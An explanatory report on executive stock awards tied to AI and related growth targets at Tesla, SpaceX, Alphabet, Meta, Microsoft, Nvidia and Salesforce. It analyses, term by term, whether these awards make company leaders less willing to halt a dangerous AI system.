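# Executive Stock Awards Tied to AI Growth, and Whether They Make Leaders Less Willing to Halt

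## How stock awards work and why they matter for halting AI

A stock award is pay in a company's own shares instead of cash. Chief executives of large American companies get much of their pay this way, and they usually receive the shares only if they stay for some years, the company reaches certain goals, or both. At a few companies, the goals now concern artificial intelligence. Tesla's 2025 award to its chief executive, Elon Musk, includes targets of a million robots and a million driverless taxis, and would be worth nearly a trillion dollars if the company met every target.

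Executives who receive these awards are often the ones who would have to decide whether to stop an AI system that turned out to be dangerous. Stopping it would probably cost them money, perhaps an enormous amount. It is harder to say whether that makes them less willing to stop it, because that depends on how the award works and who else could force the decision.

### Shares, options and conditions

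Restricted stock is a grant of shares that the executive loses unless stated conditions are met. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant. Suppose a share trades at $100 that day, and the company sets the option price at $100. If the share price later drops to $90, a restricted share is still worth $90 to an executive who meets the conditions, but the option is worth nothing, because anyone can buy the same share for less than $100. If the share price instead triples to $300, the restricted share is worth $300 and the option $200.

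In an April 2026 filing on executive pay, Tesla explains why it gives staff and executives different stock awards. Ordinary employees get restricted stock units (promises of shares), which keep some value in a bad year. Senior executives other than Musk mostly get options, because Tesla says it wants to pay the people who set its direction for raising the company's value, not merely for staying.

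The simplest condition is that shares vest, or become fully the executive's, after a set number of years of service. Other conditions concern performance. A market-value milestone is a target for the company's total stock market value. An operational milestone is a target for something the company does, such as products delivered, profit earned or computing power installed. Boards usually divide a large award into parts called tranches, each with its own conditions.

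A hypothetical AI company has 100 million shares at $100 each, so its market value is $10 billion. Its board grants the chief executive 3 million restricted shares. She has three operational milestones, which she can reach in any order: 5 million paying subscribers, one gigawatt of computing capacity and $1 billion of yearly profit.

| Tranche | Shares | Market-value milestone | Operational milestones needed |
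|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | $15 billion | any one |
| 2 | 1 million | $20 billion | any two |
| 3 | 1 million | $30 billion | all three |

In the third year the subscribers arrive and the company's value settles above $15 billion. The board certifies both facts, and the chief executive has now earned her first million shares. She still cannot sell them. Her contract says that earned shares vest at the end of the seventh year, and if she resigns in the sixth they go back to the company. (Tesla's award separates earning from vesting in this way. In many simpler awards the shares vest as soon as the company hits the target.)

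She must reach both kinds of milestone to earn a tranche. If the company gains the subscribers but its value stays at $14.9 billion, she earns nothing. If its value rises to $40 billion but she has reached only one operational milestone, she earns one tranche instead of three.

An award labelled restricted stock can work much like an option. The board in the example might deduct $100, the share price on the day of the grant, from the value of every share that vests. A share worth $150 would then bring her $50, and a share worth $95 would bring her nothing, exactly as with an option. Tesla put a deduction of this sort into Musk's 2025 restricted stock award. *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a note to clients from the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners, explains that the award had no built-in value on the day of the grant and gains value only if the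 share price rises.

Very large stock awards might affect how an executive thinks about risk. *Swinging for the Fences* (Larcker, Seru and Tayan, 2026), a Stanford study of these awards, compares them to options that pay only after a huge price rise. The executive earns little if the company improves moderately, a fortune if it improves extremely, and at worst nothing. The incentive is strongest when the company is just short of a target.

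### One award, three figures

News reports put wildly different numbers on the same award, and usually each number is correct for what it measures.

The accounting value at grant is an estimate that the company publishes for the year it makes the award. Accountants start from the share price at the time and factor in the range of outcomes the award allows. In the invented case, the 3 million shares have a market price of $300 million, and the accountants might book $150 million, given the odds of missing the targets. If every target is met, at a company value of $30 billion, each share is worth $300 and the full award is worth $900 million, or $600 million if the board deducts $100 a share. The executive receives no money until some shares vest and she sells them.

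Reported, realised and potential pay also differ widely at Tesla. The company reported Musk's total pay for 2025 as $158.4 billion. Of that, $132.3 billion was the accounting value of the big performance award, which Tesla had earlier estimated at $87.75 billion. The other $26.1 billion was for a stopgap award that Musk forfeited in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk’s Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* (2026) compares the reported total with the $1 trillion in earlier headlines, and notes that Musk realised nothing for the year because Tesla had reached none of the targets. The $1 trillion figure assumes that Tesla reaches all of them. Meridian Compensation Partners put that maximum at about $915 billion after the deduction, with Tesla worth $8.5 trillion.

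A stock award can pay far more or less than its estimated accounting value. Larcker and colleagues studied 40 awards that 28 chief executives received between 2016 and 2022 in packages of at least $100 million, excluding Musk's. The median completed award paid 25% of the estimate, counting shares at their price on the day they vested. A few large payouts raised the average to 82%. The chief executives of Axon, which makes Tasers, and the drug company Regeneron received more than three times the estimate, while five of the 16 chief executives with completed awards received nothing.

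Musk's earlier award, by contrast, gained value. Tesla's board granted it in 2018 at an expected value of $2.3 billion. It consists of options to buy 304 million shares at $23.34 each. Tesla's stock closed 2025 at $449.72, making the options worth about $130 billion.

The amount that matters for a decision to halt is how much the leader personally expects to lose by stopping, which none of the three figures quite measures. That loss depends on how likely she thought she was to meet the targets. A chief executive who is a few months from receiving a tranche gives up a lot by halting, while one who already expected to miss her targets gives up nothing. Larcker and colleagues make the related point that an award's value to its holder depends on her appetite for risk and how much of her other wealth is in the same company.

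### Why companies pay in shares

The standard explanation comes from economics, and *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave it its classic form. A principal engages an agent to act on its behalf and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would want. This is the principal-agent problem. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, but some loss will remain. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these three amounts "agency costs". Shareholders are principals, and managers are their agents. Paying managers in shares is one way to reduce agency costs, because a manager who owns shares loses money when other shareholders do.

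Companies give much the same reason for stock awards. The pay plan in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) is meant partly to align employees' interests with those of shareholders, and to attract and keep good people. An award that vests in seven years helps keep people because leaving early is expensive. Tesla also forbids its executives to undo this alignment by hedging, that is, by making side bets that would pay out if the shares fell.

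But the arrangement solves the shareholders' problem, and the people a dangerous AI system might hurt are mostly not shareholders. A manager with shares has good reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but closer alignment with shareholders may make the manager less careful about harm that would fall mostly on outsiders. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*, raises a version of this concern about AI start-ups with a safety mission. It argues that these companies can drift from their mission under the influence of everyone they pay in equity, and that guarding only against ordinary stockholders is too narrow. *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a remedy for one group of staff.

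### What counts as a halt

A halt is a decision to stop or suspend training, deploying or selling an AI system for safety reasons, at a real loss to the company. Dropping a product that sells badly or ending an experiment that nobody will miss is not a halt. Slowing down is not a halt either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the idea as a game in which two firms each pick a speed between zero and one, where zero is a halt.

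A halt is voluntary if the company chooses it and ordered if a government or court imposes it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a clear case of an ordered halt. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter against the specific method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order.

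Some cases fall between a voluntary halt and an ordered one. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It did so under protest, but the request rested on agreements that OpenAI had entered voluntarily. Use of the word "halt" also varies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) capitalizes "Halt" to mean a global moratorium that governments enforce, which would be an ordered halt.

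Pay affects voluntary and ordered halts differently. A leader deciding whether to halt voluntarily has their own money at stake in the decision. When a halt is ordered, pay can only influence things like how hard the company fights the order or what it lobbies for beforehand. Even there, motives are hard to infer. A company with no stock awards might have contested the June directive on the same grounds as Anthropic, which argued that the trick was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm.

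### The argument in four premises

The case against these awards is simple to state, and it is easier to test in pieces.

1. *A halt would cost the leader a great deal personally.* This is false if the share price would barely move, or if the leader never expected the award to pay.
2. *Losses of that kind change what leaders decide.* Evidence that leaders with big stakes stop dangerous products as readily as leaders without them would refute it.
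3. *The leader controls the decision, and nobody else can readily force it.* It takes only one board, court or regulator that is able and willing to overrule the leader to refute this.
4. *Nothing in the pay terms offsets the loss.* A clause that made up for the loss, for instance by waiving targets after a safety halt, would refute it for that award.

Therefore these awards make a halt less likely.

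The premises are about particular people at particular companies, so the argument could hold at one company but not at another. They also need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with the contract can check the fourth. The third depends on share votes, board powers and law, and leaders face few legal limits so far. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. The second premise is about human behaviour, so no one can settle it by reading a contract.

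The conclusion is that a halt is less likely than it would be if the same leader, in the same position, had no such award. This is a weaker claim than saying the awards are why nobody halts, which competition and investor pressure could also explain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading AI developers increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company which pauses while the others carry on could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer, and adds that the companies' investors have bet on speed. A chief executive on a flat salary would face the same pressures. In the game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the players are firms rather than executives, and they can still end up racing.

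Many of these leaders already own large blocks of shares, which would lose value in a halt even if the board had never promised them more. Waiving the targets in an award would not restore that value. A leader's exposure, the money he or she would personally lose if AI growth stopped or slowed, can therefore be huge even when the award is modest. The award supports the argument only to the extent that it adds to what the leader already stood to lose.

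## Tesla's 2025 award, term by term

Tesla's board granted Musk the award on September 3, 2025, and shareholders approved it on November 6. Tesla published the award agreement the next day. Its terms determine how much the award adds to what Musk already stood to lose in a halt.

### Twelve tranches

The award is 423,743,904 shares of restricted stock in twelve equal tranches of 35,311,992. The first tranche requires Tesla's market value to reach $2.0 trillion. The next nine each require another $500 billion, up to $6.5 trillion, and the last two require $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla's average value must reach the mark over both the previous six months and the previous thirty days, so a brief spike is not enough. Musk has ten years, until September 2035, to meet the targets.

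Each tranche also requires operational milestones, and there are twelve of these. Four concern products: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software (Full Self-Driving, or FSD), 1 million robots delivered and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. The other eight are profit targets of $50 billion, $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion and $300 billion, plus three of $400 billion. Profit here means adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, taxes, depreciation, stock pay and a few other items) over four consecutive quarters. No quarter can count towards more than one of the $400 billion targets, so Tesla would have to make that much in three separate years to meet all three.

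The first tranche requires any one operational milestone, the second any two, and so on up to the twelfth, which requires all twelve. Nine of the milestones (the vehicle target and the eight profit targets) name no AI product, so on paper Musk could earn nine tranches without Tesla delivering a robot or running a robotaxi. This is realistic for the first tranche but far-fetched for the ninth, because Tesla is very unlikely to make $400 billion a year from ordinary cars. Conversely, the four product milestones alone would meet the operational requirement for four tranches, even if Tesla's profit never rose.

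Once Tesla reaches a milestone, it counts permanently, so the timing of a halt could matter. The robotaxi target is a daily average over three months, so a two-week suspension during that period would lower the average. A suspension the day after the period ended would not affect that milestone, although it might still hurt the share price.

Tesla cannot reach the targets simply by making large acquisitions. If it buys a company for more than $20 billion, every market-value milestone it has not yet reached rises by the purchase price, and a similar rule raises the profit targets. Directors with no personal interest in the award decide whether Tesla has met each milestone.

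### What counts as a robot or a robotaxi

The contract defines a "Bot" as "any robot or other physical product with mobility using artificial intelligence" that Tesla makes or has made for it, other than a vehicle. It names Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as a qualifying product. The definition sets no minimum size, price or ability, so a small wheeled toy that steered itself with AI would fit the wording too. But the directors have the final say on what counts and must follow the award's intended objectives, so they would probably reject the toy.

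A robot normally counts only when control of it passes to a third party, which excludes robots that Tesla keeps in its own factories. Sales to Musk's other companies appear to count, because those companies are not Tesla subsidiaries.

A "Robotaxi" is a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". The contract does not mention people who supervise or steer the car remotely. "FSD" covers any advanced driving system with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", including the version Tesla sells today, which requires a driver to watch the road. An FSD subscription counts if anyone other than Tesla pays for it, once or repeatedly. Free trials do not count, but there is no minimum price, so Tesla could get closer to 10 million subscriptions by charging less.

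The same car can count towards the vehicle, subscription and robotaxi targets if Tesla delivers it with a paid FSD subscription and it then operates as a robotaxi.

None of these definitions contains a safety standard. They set no maximum crash rate or limit on injuries, and they do not require a regulator to approve the product. A robot still counts if it injures its owner or is recalled. Tesla must obey the law regardless, and it cannot run taxis where it has no permit. Tesla's directors cannot now add a safety condition to the milestones on their own, because changing the agreement also requires Musk's signature.

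### Earning, vesting and selling

Once Musk has earned a tranche, he can vote the shares as he likes, but he loses them if he quits before they vest. Shares he earns in the first five years vest in March 2033, seven and a half years after the grant, and shares he earns later vest in September 2035.

Musk also has to wait five years after earning a tranche before he can sell the shares, except to pay taxes. If Tesla meets the conditions for the first tranche in September 2029, he gets the voting rights immediately, the shares vest in March 2033, and he can sell them from September 2034. A halt in 2031 could not take that tranche away from him, but it could lower the price he gets for the shares.

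Musk can qualify for the award as chief executive or, if the disinterested directors approve, as head of product development or operations. To earn the last two tranches, he must also produce a plan for choosing the next chief executive, and the directors must accept it.

If Tesla dismisses Musk without cause, or he dies or becomes disabled, the shares he has already earned vest at once and he forfeits the rest. "Cause" includes gross misconduct that materially harms Tesla, a felony conviction, and continuous, wilful refusal to follow the board's reasonable directives. Harm to people outside Tesla is not a separate ground. If the board ordered a halt and Musk persistently defied it, the board could dismiss him for cause for refusing its directives, and he would forfeit even earned tranches that had not yet vested.

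### What the shares would be worth

When the board designed the award, each tranche equaled 1% of Tesla's shares, including shares the company had yet to issue. At a market value of $2.0 trillion, 1% of Tesla is worth $20 billion. The award deducts an offset of $334.09, the share price on the day of the grant, for every share that vests. For one tranche, the offset is about $11.8 billion, which Musk can pay in cash or by giving up shares. That leaves him about $8.2 billion.

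The real figure is now lower. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives 3,952,757,946 shares outstanding on October 15, 2026, so a tranche has shrunk to 0.89% of the company. At a market value of $2.0 trillion each share would be worth $506 and the tranche $17.9 billion, or $6.1 billion after the offset. The same arithmetic gives these totals for larger parts of the award, if the number of shares stays the same and the price holds until vesting:

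| Tesla's market value | Share price | Tranches earned | Total value after the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0 trillion | $506 | 1 | $6.1 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | $632 | 2 | $21 billion |
| $3.5 trillion | $885 | 4 | $78 billion |
| $8.5 trillion | $2,150 | 12 | $770 billion |

The maximum is $770 billion, well below the $1 trillion reported in headlines. The headline figure is roughly what the twelve tranches would be worth on the original share count before the offset (12% of $8.5 trillion).

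The offset makes the award more sensitive to the share price than ordinary stock. If Tesla's shares fell 10% from $506, an ordinary shareholder would lose 10%, but Musk's first tranche would lose 29% of its value.

The contract measures market value by multiplying the share price by all outstanding shares. Tesla issued the award's 424 million shares to Musk at the outset, though he has earned none of them, so they appear to count towards the milestones he needs to earn them. They make up about a tenth of outstanding shares, or roughly $214 billion at the $2.0 trillion milestone.

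The award's accounting value increased from $87.75 billion to $132.3 billion, most likely because Tesla's share price rose between September 2025 and the shareholder vote. The board had made a stopgap "interim award" in 2025 while shareholder Richard Tornetta's lawsuit over Musk's 2018 award was undecided. Tesla's share plan already provided for the interim award to be forfeited after a ruling in the case. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 award in December 2025, and Musk gave up the interim award in April 2026, so it no longer adds to what he would lose in a halt.

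### Progress by late 2026

Musk had earned no tranches by the autumn of 2026. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's third-quarter results, reports that the company's shares closed at $386.47 on October 21. At that price, Tesla is worth about $1.53 trillion. Most of the other figures below come from the same account and from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), which counts vehicles and subscriptions as the award defines them.

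| Milestone | Target | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, first tranche | $2.0 trillion | $1.53 trillion |
| Vehicles delivered | 20 million | about 10.2 million |
| Active FSD subscriptions | 10 million | 1.74 million |
| Robots delivered | 1 million | none expected before 2027 |
| Robotaxis in operation | 1 million | driverless rides in six cities by July |
| Adjusted EBITDA, lowest target | $50 billion | $15.3 billion in the year to June |

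Tesla could meet the vehicle target without increasing its sales or releasing a new AI product. It delivered 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter and about 1.74 million over four quarters (Tesla, 2026). At that rate, its cumulative deliveries would pass 20 million in the spring of 2032.

Subscriptions might reach their target sooner. They grew 67% in a year, and at that rate, which would be hard to sustain, they would reach 10 million in early 2030. More than three quarters of new Teslas in North America now come with a subscription.

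The other two product targets are much further away. Tesla says the first Optimus robots will stay in-house to collect training data, so they will not count. On the October earnings call, Tesla said it expected to deliver robots to outside customers in 2027 and to be making 20,000 a week by the end of that year (郭, 2026, *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*). At that rate, making a million would take just under a year. But production is starting from almost nothing, and in July Tesla was still installing the production line.

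Tesla put its first Cybercabs, cars designed as robotaxis, into service in Austin on September 3. The factory can build a little over 125,000 a year, so building a million would take up to eight years, although Tesla can also use its other models as robotaxis. The US road safety regulator has sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The regulator is checking this under federal law, and the award plays no part in it.

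Tesla would have to more than triple its adjusted EBITDA to reach the first profit target, but its operating income fell 56% in the third quarter of 2026 as spending on AI and Optimus rose (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Research spending lowers adjusted EBITDA, so work on robots and self-driving makes the profit targets harder to reach in the short run. The cost of Musk's award does not, because that measure excludes stock pay.

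### If Tesla changes hands

A change in control, such as a takeover, removes the operational milestones. Musk would then earn tranches on market value alone, based on the last closing price or the price the buyer paid, whichever was higher, with no six-month average. The tranches he earned would vest immediately, and he would forfeit the rest.

If Tesla were sold at the October share price, Musk would lose the entire award under this rule. A buyer would have to pay 31% more, about $506 a share, for him to receive even the first tranche. Tesla says the rule is meant to align him with other shareholders when they consider an offer, and it does give him a reason to hold out for a high price. But if an offer valued the company above $2.0 trillion, he might prefer a sale to the slow work of delivering a million robots.

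A takeover counts, and so does the replacement of most of the board within twelve months by directors whom the previous board did not endorse. If shareholders replaced the board in this way to force a halt while Tesla was worth less than $2.0 trillion, Musk would lose everything he had not yet earned.

Under the contract, a merger does not count as a change of ownership if Tesla's existing shareholders keep at least half the votes in Tesla or its new parent, in substantially the same proportions as before. The milestones then stay in place. This could matter if Tesla merges with SpaceX. Tesla refused to take questions about that possibility on its October call, 郭 reported.

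### The board's case, and the objection to it

The board set long vesting dates to encourage Musk to stay at Tesla and included the offset so that it would pay him only for growth. Before the vote, board chair Robyn Denholm warned shareholders that Tesla might lose him if they rejected the award. Musk also wanted about a quarter of the votes, which the award would help him get. The board can fairly say that other shareholders do well before he does, because anyone who bought on the day of the grant will have made 51% by the time Tesla is worth $2.0 trillion on the present share count.

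The main objection is that the early tranches are much easier to earn than the talk of a million robots suggests. Musk can meet the operational milestones in any order. The vehicle and subscription targets alone would satisfy the operational requirements for two tranches, worth $21 billion if Tesla's market value reached $2.5 trillion, and neither target requires a car that can drive without supervision. Tesla's shares would have to rise only about 3% a year from the October price to reach the first market-value milestone before the award expires. A separate clause can also excuse the robot, robotaxi and subscription targets after events outside Tesla's control, such as new regulation.

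This objection holds for the first few tranches, but Musk gets most of the $770 billion only if Tesla becomes several times more valuable and far more profitable. He also cannot earn the twelfth tranche without the robots and the robotaxis.

The early targets are lenient, but that protects Musk's award from a halt less than it seems to. He can meet the operational condition for the first tranche with ordinary cars, so suspending Optimus or the robotaxis would not put that condition out of reach. But the tranche also has a market-value condition. In October 2026 Tesla was worth about 100 times its latest yearly adjusted EBITDA, a price that makes little sense for a carmaker and presumably reflects what investors hope to get from robots and self-driving. If a halt damaged those hopes, Musk could lose the first tranche however many cars Tesla sold.

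## AI targets in other companies' pay plans

Tesla's award combines targets for market value, profit and products. Most other companies use only one or two kinds of target, and a halt would affect some kinds much more than others. Many pay plans at companies that build or sell AI never mention AI. The main targets in these companies' plans are the company's value, its shareholders' return compared with other companies', profit, the amount of a product sold or used, and computing capacity.

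### SpaceX: a Mars colony and data centres in space

SpaceX launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. In February 2026 it absorbed Musk's company xAI, which develops the AI model Grok. The terms of Musk's two large SpaceX stock awards appear in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public.

SpaceX's board granted Musk the first award in January 2026. It consists of 1 billion restricted shares in fifteen equal tranches, with market-value milestones from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. Every tranche also requires a permanent Mars colony with at least one million inhabitants. Only the last tranche requires a value of $7.5 trillion, although Fortune (2026) reported that none of the shares vest unless SpaceX founds the colony and reaches that value. If the colony existed and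 SpaceX were worth $3 trillion, Musk would get six tranches, or 400 million shares.

The second award began at xAI in November 2025. After the merger, it entitled Musk to 0.2% of SpaceX at each of twelve valuations from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, with no operational milestone. He had already earned the first tranche of 25,172,695 shares. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced the whole award, including those shares, with 302,072,285 restricted shares. The valuations stayed the same, but every tranche now also requires data centres beyond Earth "capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year".

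Some reports, such as *SpaceX Grants Musk 200M Shares for 1M-Person Mars Colony and $7.5T Valuation*, give much smaller share counts of 200 million and 60.4 million. These are the same awards before SpaceX's five-for-one stock split on May 4, 2026. The second award was exactly 60,414,457 shares before the split, which equals 302,072,285 after it.

A hundred terawatts is nearly 30 times the average output of all the world's power stations. "Per year" probably means SpaceX must be able to add that much capacity annually, because elsewhere in the filing it describes annual growth in computing. SpaceX hopes a base on the Moon will one day allow growth on the scale of a terawatt a year.

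Bloomberg Law's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) gives the combined value of the awards at their top market-value milestones. In *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026), SpaceX expected to sell its shares at $135 each. That price would value the company at about $1.77 trillion, above the first three milestones of the Mars award and the first two of the data-centre award. But none of the awarded shares can vest until the colony or the data centres exist.

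These awards therefore probably add little to what a halt would cost Musk in the next few years, and the March replacement reduced that amount. Under the old terms, he would have kept his first tranche and apparently earned a second once SpaceX was worth $1.565 trillion. At $135 a share, the two tranches would be worth $6.8 billion. A halt that held the valuation down could have cost him the second tranche, but under the new terms he would not receive it soon even without a halt. SpaceX may have had other reasons for the change, which also gave Musk shares with ten votes each. A halt could still cost him a great deal by lowering the value of the SpaceX shares he already owns.

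The awards have no time limit, as Ervine (2026) points out about the Mars shares in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*. Musk only has to be working at SpaceX when the board certifies the milestones. A year's halt would delay these awards, whereas at Tesla it would use up one of the ten years he has to meet the targets. The data-centre milestone depends on capacity, not on what the computers do, so SpaceX could stop training Grok, rent its computers to other companies and still make progress towards 100 terawatts, as long as it kept building data centres.

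This assumes Musk thinks the colony and the data centres are a long way off. If he expects both within his career, the awards give him more to lose than an outsider would calculate.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, has a much nearer target. He holds 4 million performance-based stock options, which originally vested according to free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for new buildings and equipment. In January 2026 the board switched to adjusted EBITDA, and 371,125 options now vest for every $10 billion of it that SpaceX earns between 2025 and 2029, after a further year of service. Cancelling a data centre could have helped Johnsen under the old measure by saving cash. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out construction costs, so he now gains nothing from that saving and loses credit for any profit the data centre would have made.

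Other SpaceX pay has no product or profit targets. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, received options on about 3.5 million shares in October 2025, which vest if she stays until 2031. She can buy the shares at $42.40 each, so the options would be worth about $328 million at a share price of $135.

### Alphabet: a stake in driverless taxis

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, received a three-year award in March 2026. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the award's four parts, two of which depend on the value of the Alphabet subsidiaries Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Wing, which delivers goods by drone.

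| Part of the award | Target value | Maximum at grant prices | Condition besides staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet shares | $84 million | $84 million | none |
| Alphabet performance shares | $126 million | $252 million | return compared with the S&P 100 |
| Waymo units | $130 million | $260 million | rise in the value of a Waymo unit |
| Wing units | $45 million | $90 million | rise in the value of a Wing unit |

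Including three years' salary, the maximum is $692 million, the figure Fortune (2026) reported. Pichai could receive more, because that figure uses prices from the start of the award. One part of his 2022 award had a target value of $63 million. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), it paid out twice the target number of shares, which were worth $423 million at the end of 2025 because Alphabet's share price had risen so much.

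The Waymo units are the only part of Pichai's award that clearly rewards success in a particular AI business. He earns none of them if a unit is worth no more after three years than at the start. Suspending the taxis after a serious accident could therefore cost him the largest part of the award. The accident itself could do the same, so he also has a reason to prevent one. But a halt to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, would leave Waymo's taxis on the road and affect him financially mainly through Alphabet's own shares.

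The performance shares depend on how Alphabet's total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) compares with that of the rest of the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. Pichai gets the target number of shares if Alphabet ranks at the 55th percentile and double if it reaches the 75th. If a halt dropped Alphabet from the 75th percentile to the 55th, he would lose half of these shares, worth $126 million at grant prices, and the rest would also be worth less.

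Under this arrangement, a company loses more by halting alone than by halting with its rivals. If shares in Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia fell along with Alphabet's, Alphabet would not lose its place to them, though it could still fall behind the banks and drug companies in the index. A leader with this kind of target who worries about being the only one to stop has a personal reason to prefer an industry-wide halt.

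### Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia: AI behind general targets

In March 2026 Meta gave its senior executives stock options for the first time since it went public in 2012. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) describes them as an effort to keep executives during an expensive AI race. The only targets are share prices, which range from $1,116 to $3,727 across seven tranches. Fortune (2026) calculated in April that Meta's shares would have to rise 66% to reach the lowest target.

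Dey and Paul of Reuters report that Meta has until February 2028 to reach the price targets. If it misses them, the options still vest in instalments by August 2030, and they expire in March 2031. So a halt in 2027 would not cancel the options, but they would expire worthless if the shares had not passed $1,116 by then.

Meta gave these options to the people whose advice Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, would probably want before halting a model, including the heads of technology, products and finance and the chief legal officer. Zuckerberg did not receive any. Fortune (2026) reported that the pay data firm Equilar estimated the options could be worth up to $625.6 million to each of six executives if Meta reached a market value of $9 trillion.

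Microsoft uses more ordinary business measures. The data service Fintool describes stock awards for its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that depend on growth in cloud and consumer services and increase if Microsoft's three-year return is high enough compared with other companies'. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud business, so even without a separate AI target, the awards depend on growth that a halt could slow.

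A setback in one product line can affect pay under such a plan, as it did at Microsoft. Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 fell about 6%, from $96.4 million to $90.6 million. A 5% fall in revenue from Xbox games and services reduced his cash bonus, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* adds that gaming was the only division to miss its targets. A halt that hurt cloud sales could cost him more, because most of his pay is in stock.

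At Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, chief executive Jensen Huang's performance shares for fiscal 2025 depended on operating profit and on shareholder return compared with the S&P 500. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI chips, so its profit target was in practice an AI target.

Companies also look at one another's plans when setting executive pay. Alphabet compares its pay with that of a group that includes Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. In November 2025 the electric-car maker Rivian gave its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, a ten-year option award modelled on Tesla's. The award has targets for share price, operating profit and cash flow but, unlike Tesla's, none for robots or robotaxis.

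### AI goals in ordinary bonuses

Outside the AI industry, very few companies have put AI in their pay plans. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty, managing director of the consultancy Pearl Meyer, describes the firm's review of about 2,500 annual shareholder filings from 2026. The review found that 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executive incentives. Of those, only 12%, or about seven companies, had an explicit AI metric, while 60% made AI part of a broader goal, such as modernising the company's technology, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

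Most of these plans reward executives for introducing AI, training staff to use it or reorganising work around it, rather than for any profit it brings. Haggerty warns that a target for deploying AI tools can pay out even if hardly anyone uses them. Such a target could also discourage an executive from withdrawing a tool that turned out to be unsafe, although the sums are usually small. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social goal with an AI adoption goal worth roughly 5% of the annual plan. An executive there with a target bonus of $1 million would lose about $50,000 by missing the AI goal.

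Noah Kaplan of FW Cook, another pay consultancy, makes a similar point in Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*. Strategic and individual goals usually make up 20% to 30% of a bonus, and AI is only part of that. Kaplan thinks most companies include AI to signal that it matters, rather than to pay for particular results.

At Salesforce, a software company, half of the performance option award for fiscal 2027 depends on recurring revenue from Agentforce, its AI agent product, and Data 360, a data product. The other half depends on "Agentic Work Units", a count of the tasks that AI agents complete for customers. If Salesforce suspended the agents for two months, it would record almost no work units in that time.

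Kaplan does not expect every company to follow. AI makes business so hard to predict that boards may struggle to set targets several years ahead, and some may go back to rewarding the share price. Their pay plans would then mention AI less, but executives could have more to lose from a halt that investors disliked.

### Which targets a halt would hit

The effect of a halt depends partly on what the company stops. Withdrawing a product cuts sales at once, while pausing the training of its successor may not affect sales for months.

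| What the pay rewards | Example | If the company withdraws an AI product | If it only pauses training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product sales or use | Salesforce's work units | direct loss | little effect at first |
| Computing capacity | SpaceX's space data centres | no direct effect if building continues | no direct effect if building continues |
| Profit | Johnsen's options at SpaceX | indirect loss through lower revenue | possible gain at first, as costs fall |
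| Company value | Meta's options | indirect loss if the share price falls | the same |
| Return compared with other companies | Pichai's performance shares | indirect loss, smaller if rivals halt too | the same |
| Staying in the job | Shotwell's options at SpaceX | same number of options, worth less if the share price falls | the same |

Profit targets have the least predictable effect on an executive's willingness to pause. Training a large model is expensive, so a pause can raise this year's profit but reduce profit later, when customers move to a rival's newer model. An executive with one year left on a profit target might gain from a pause that would hurt an executive with five years left.

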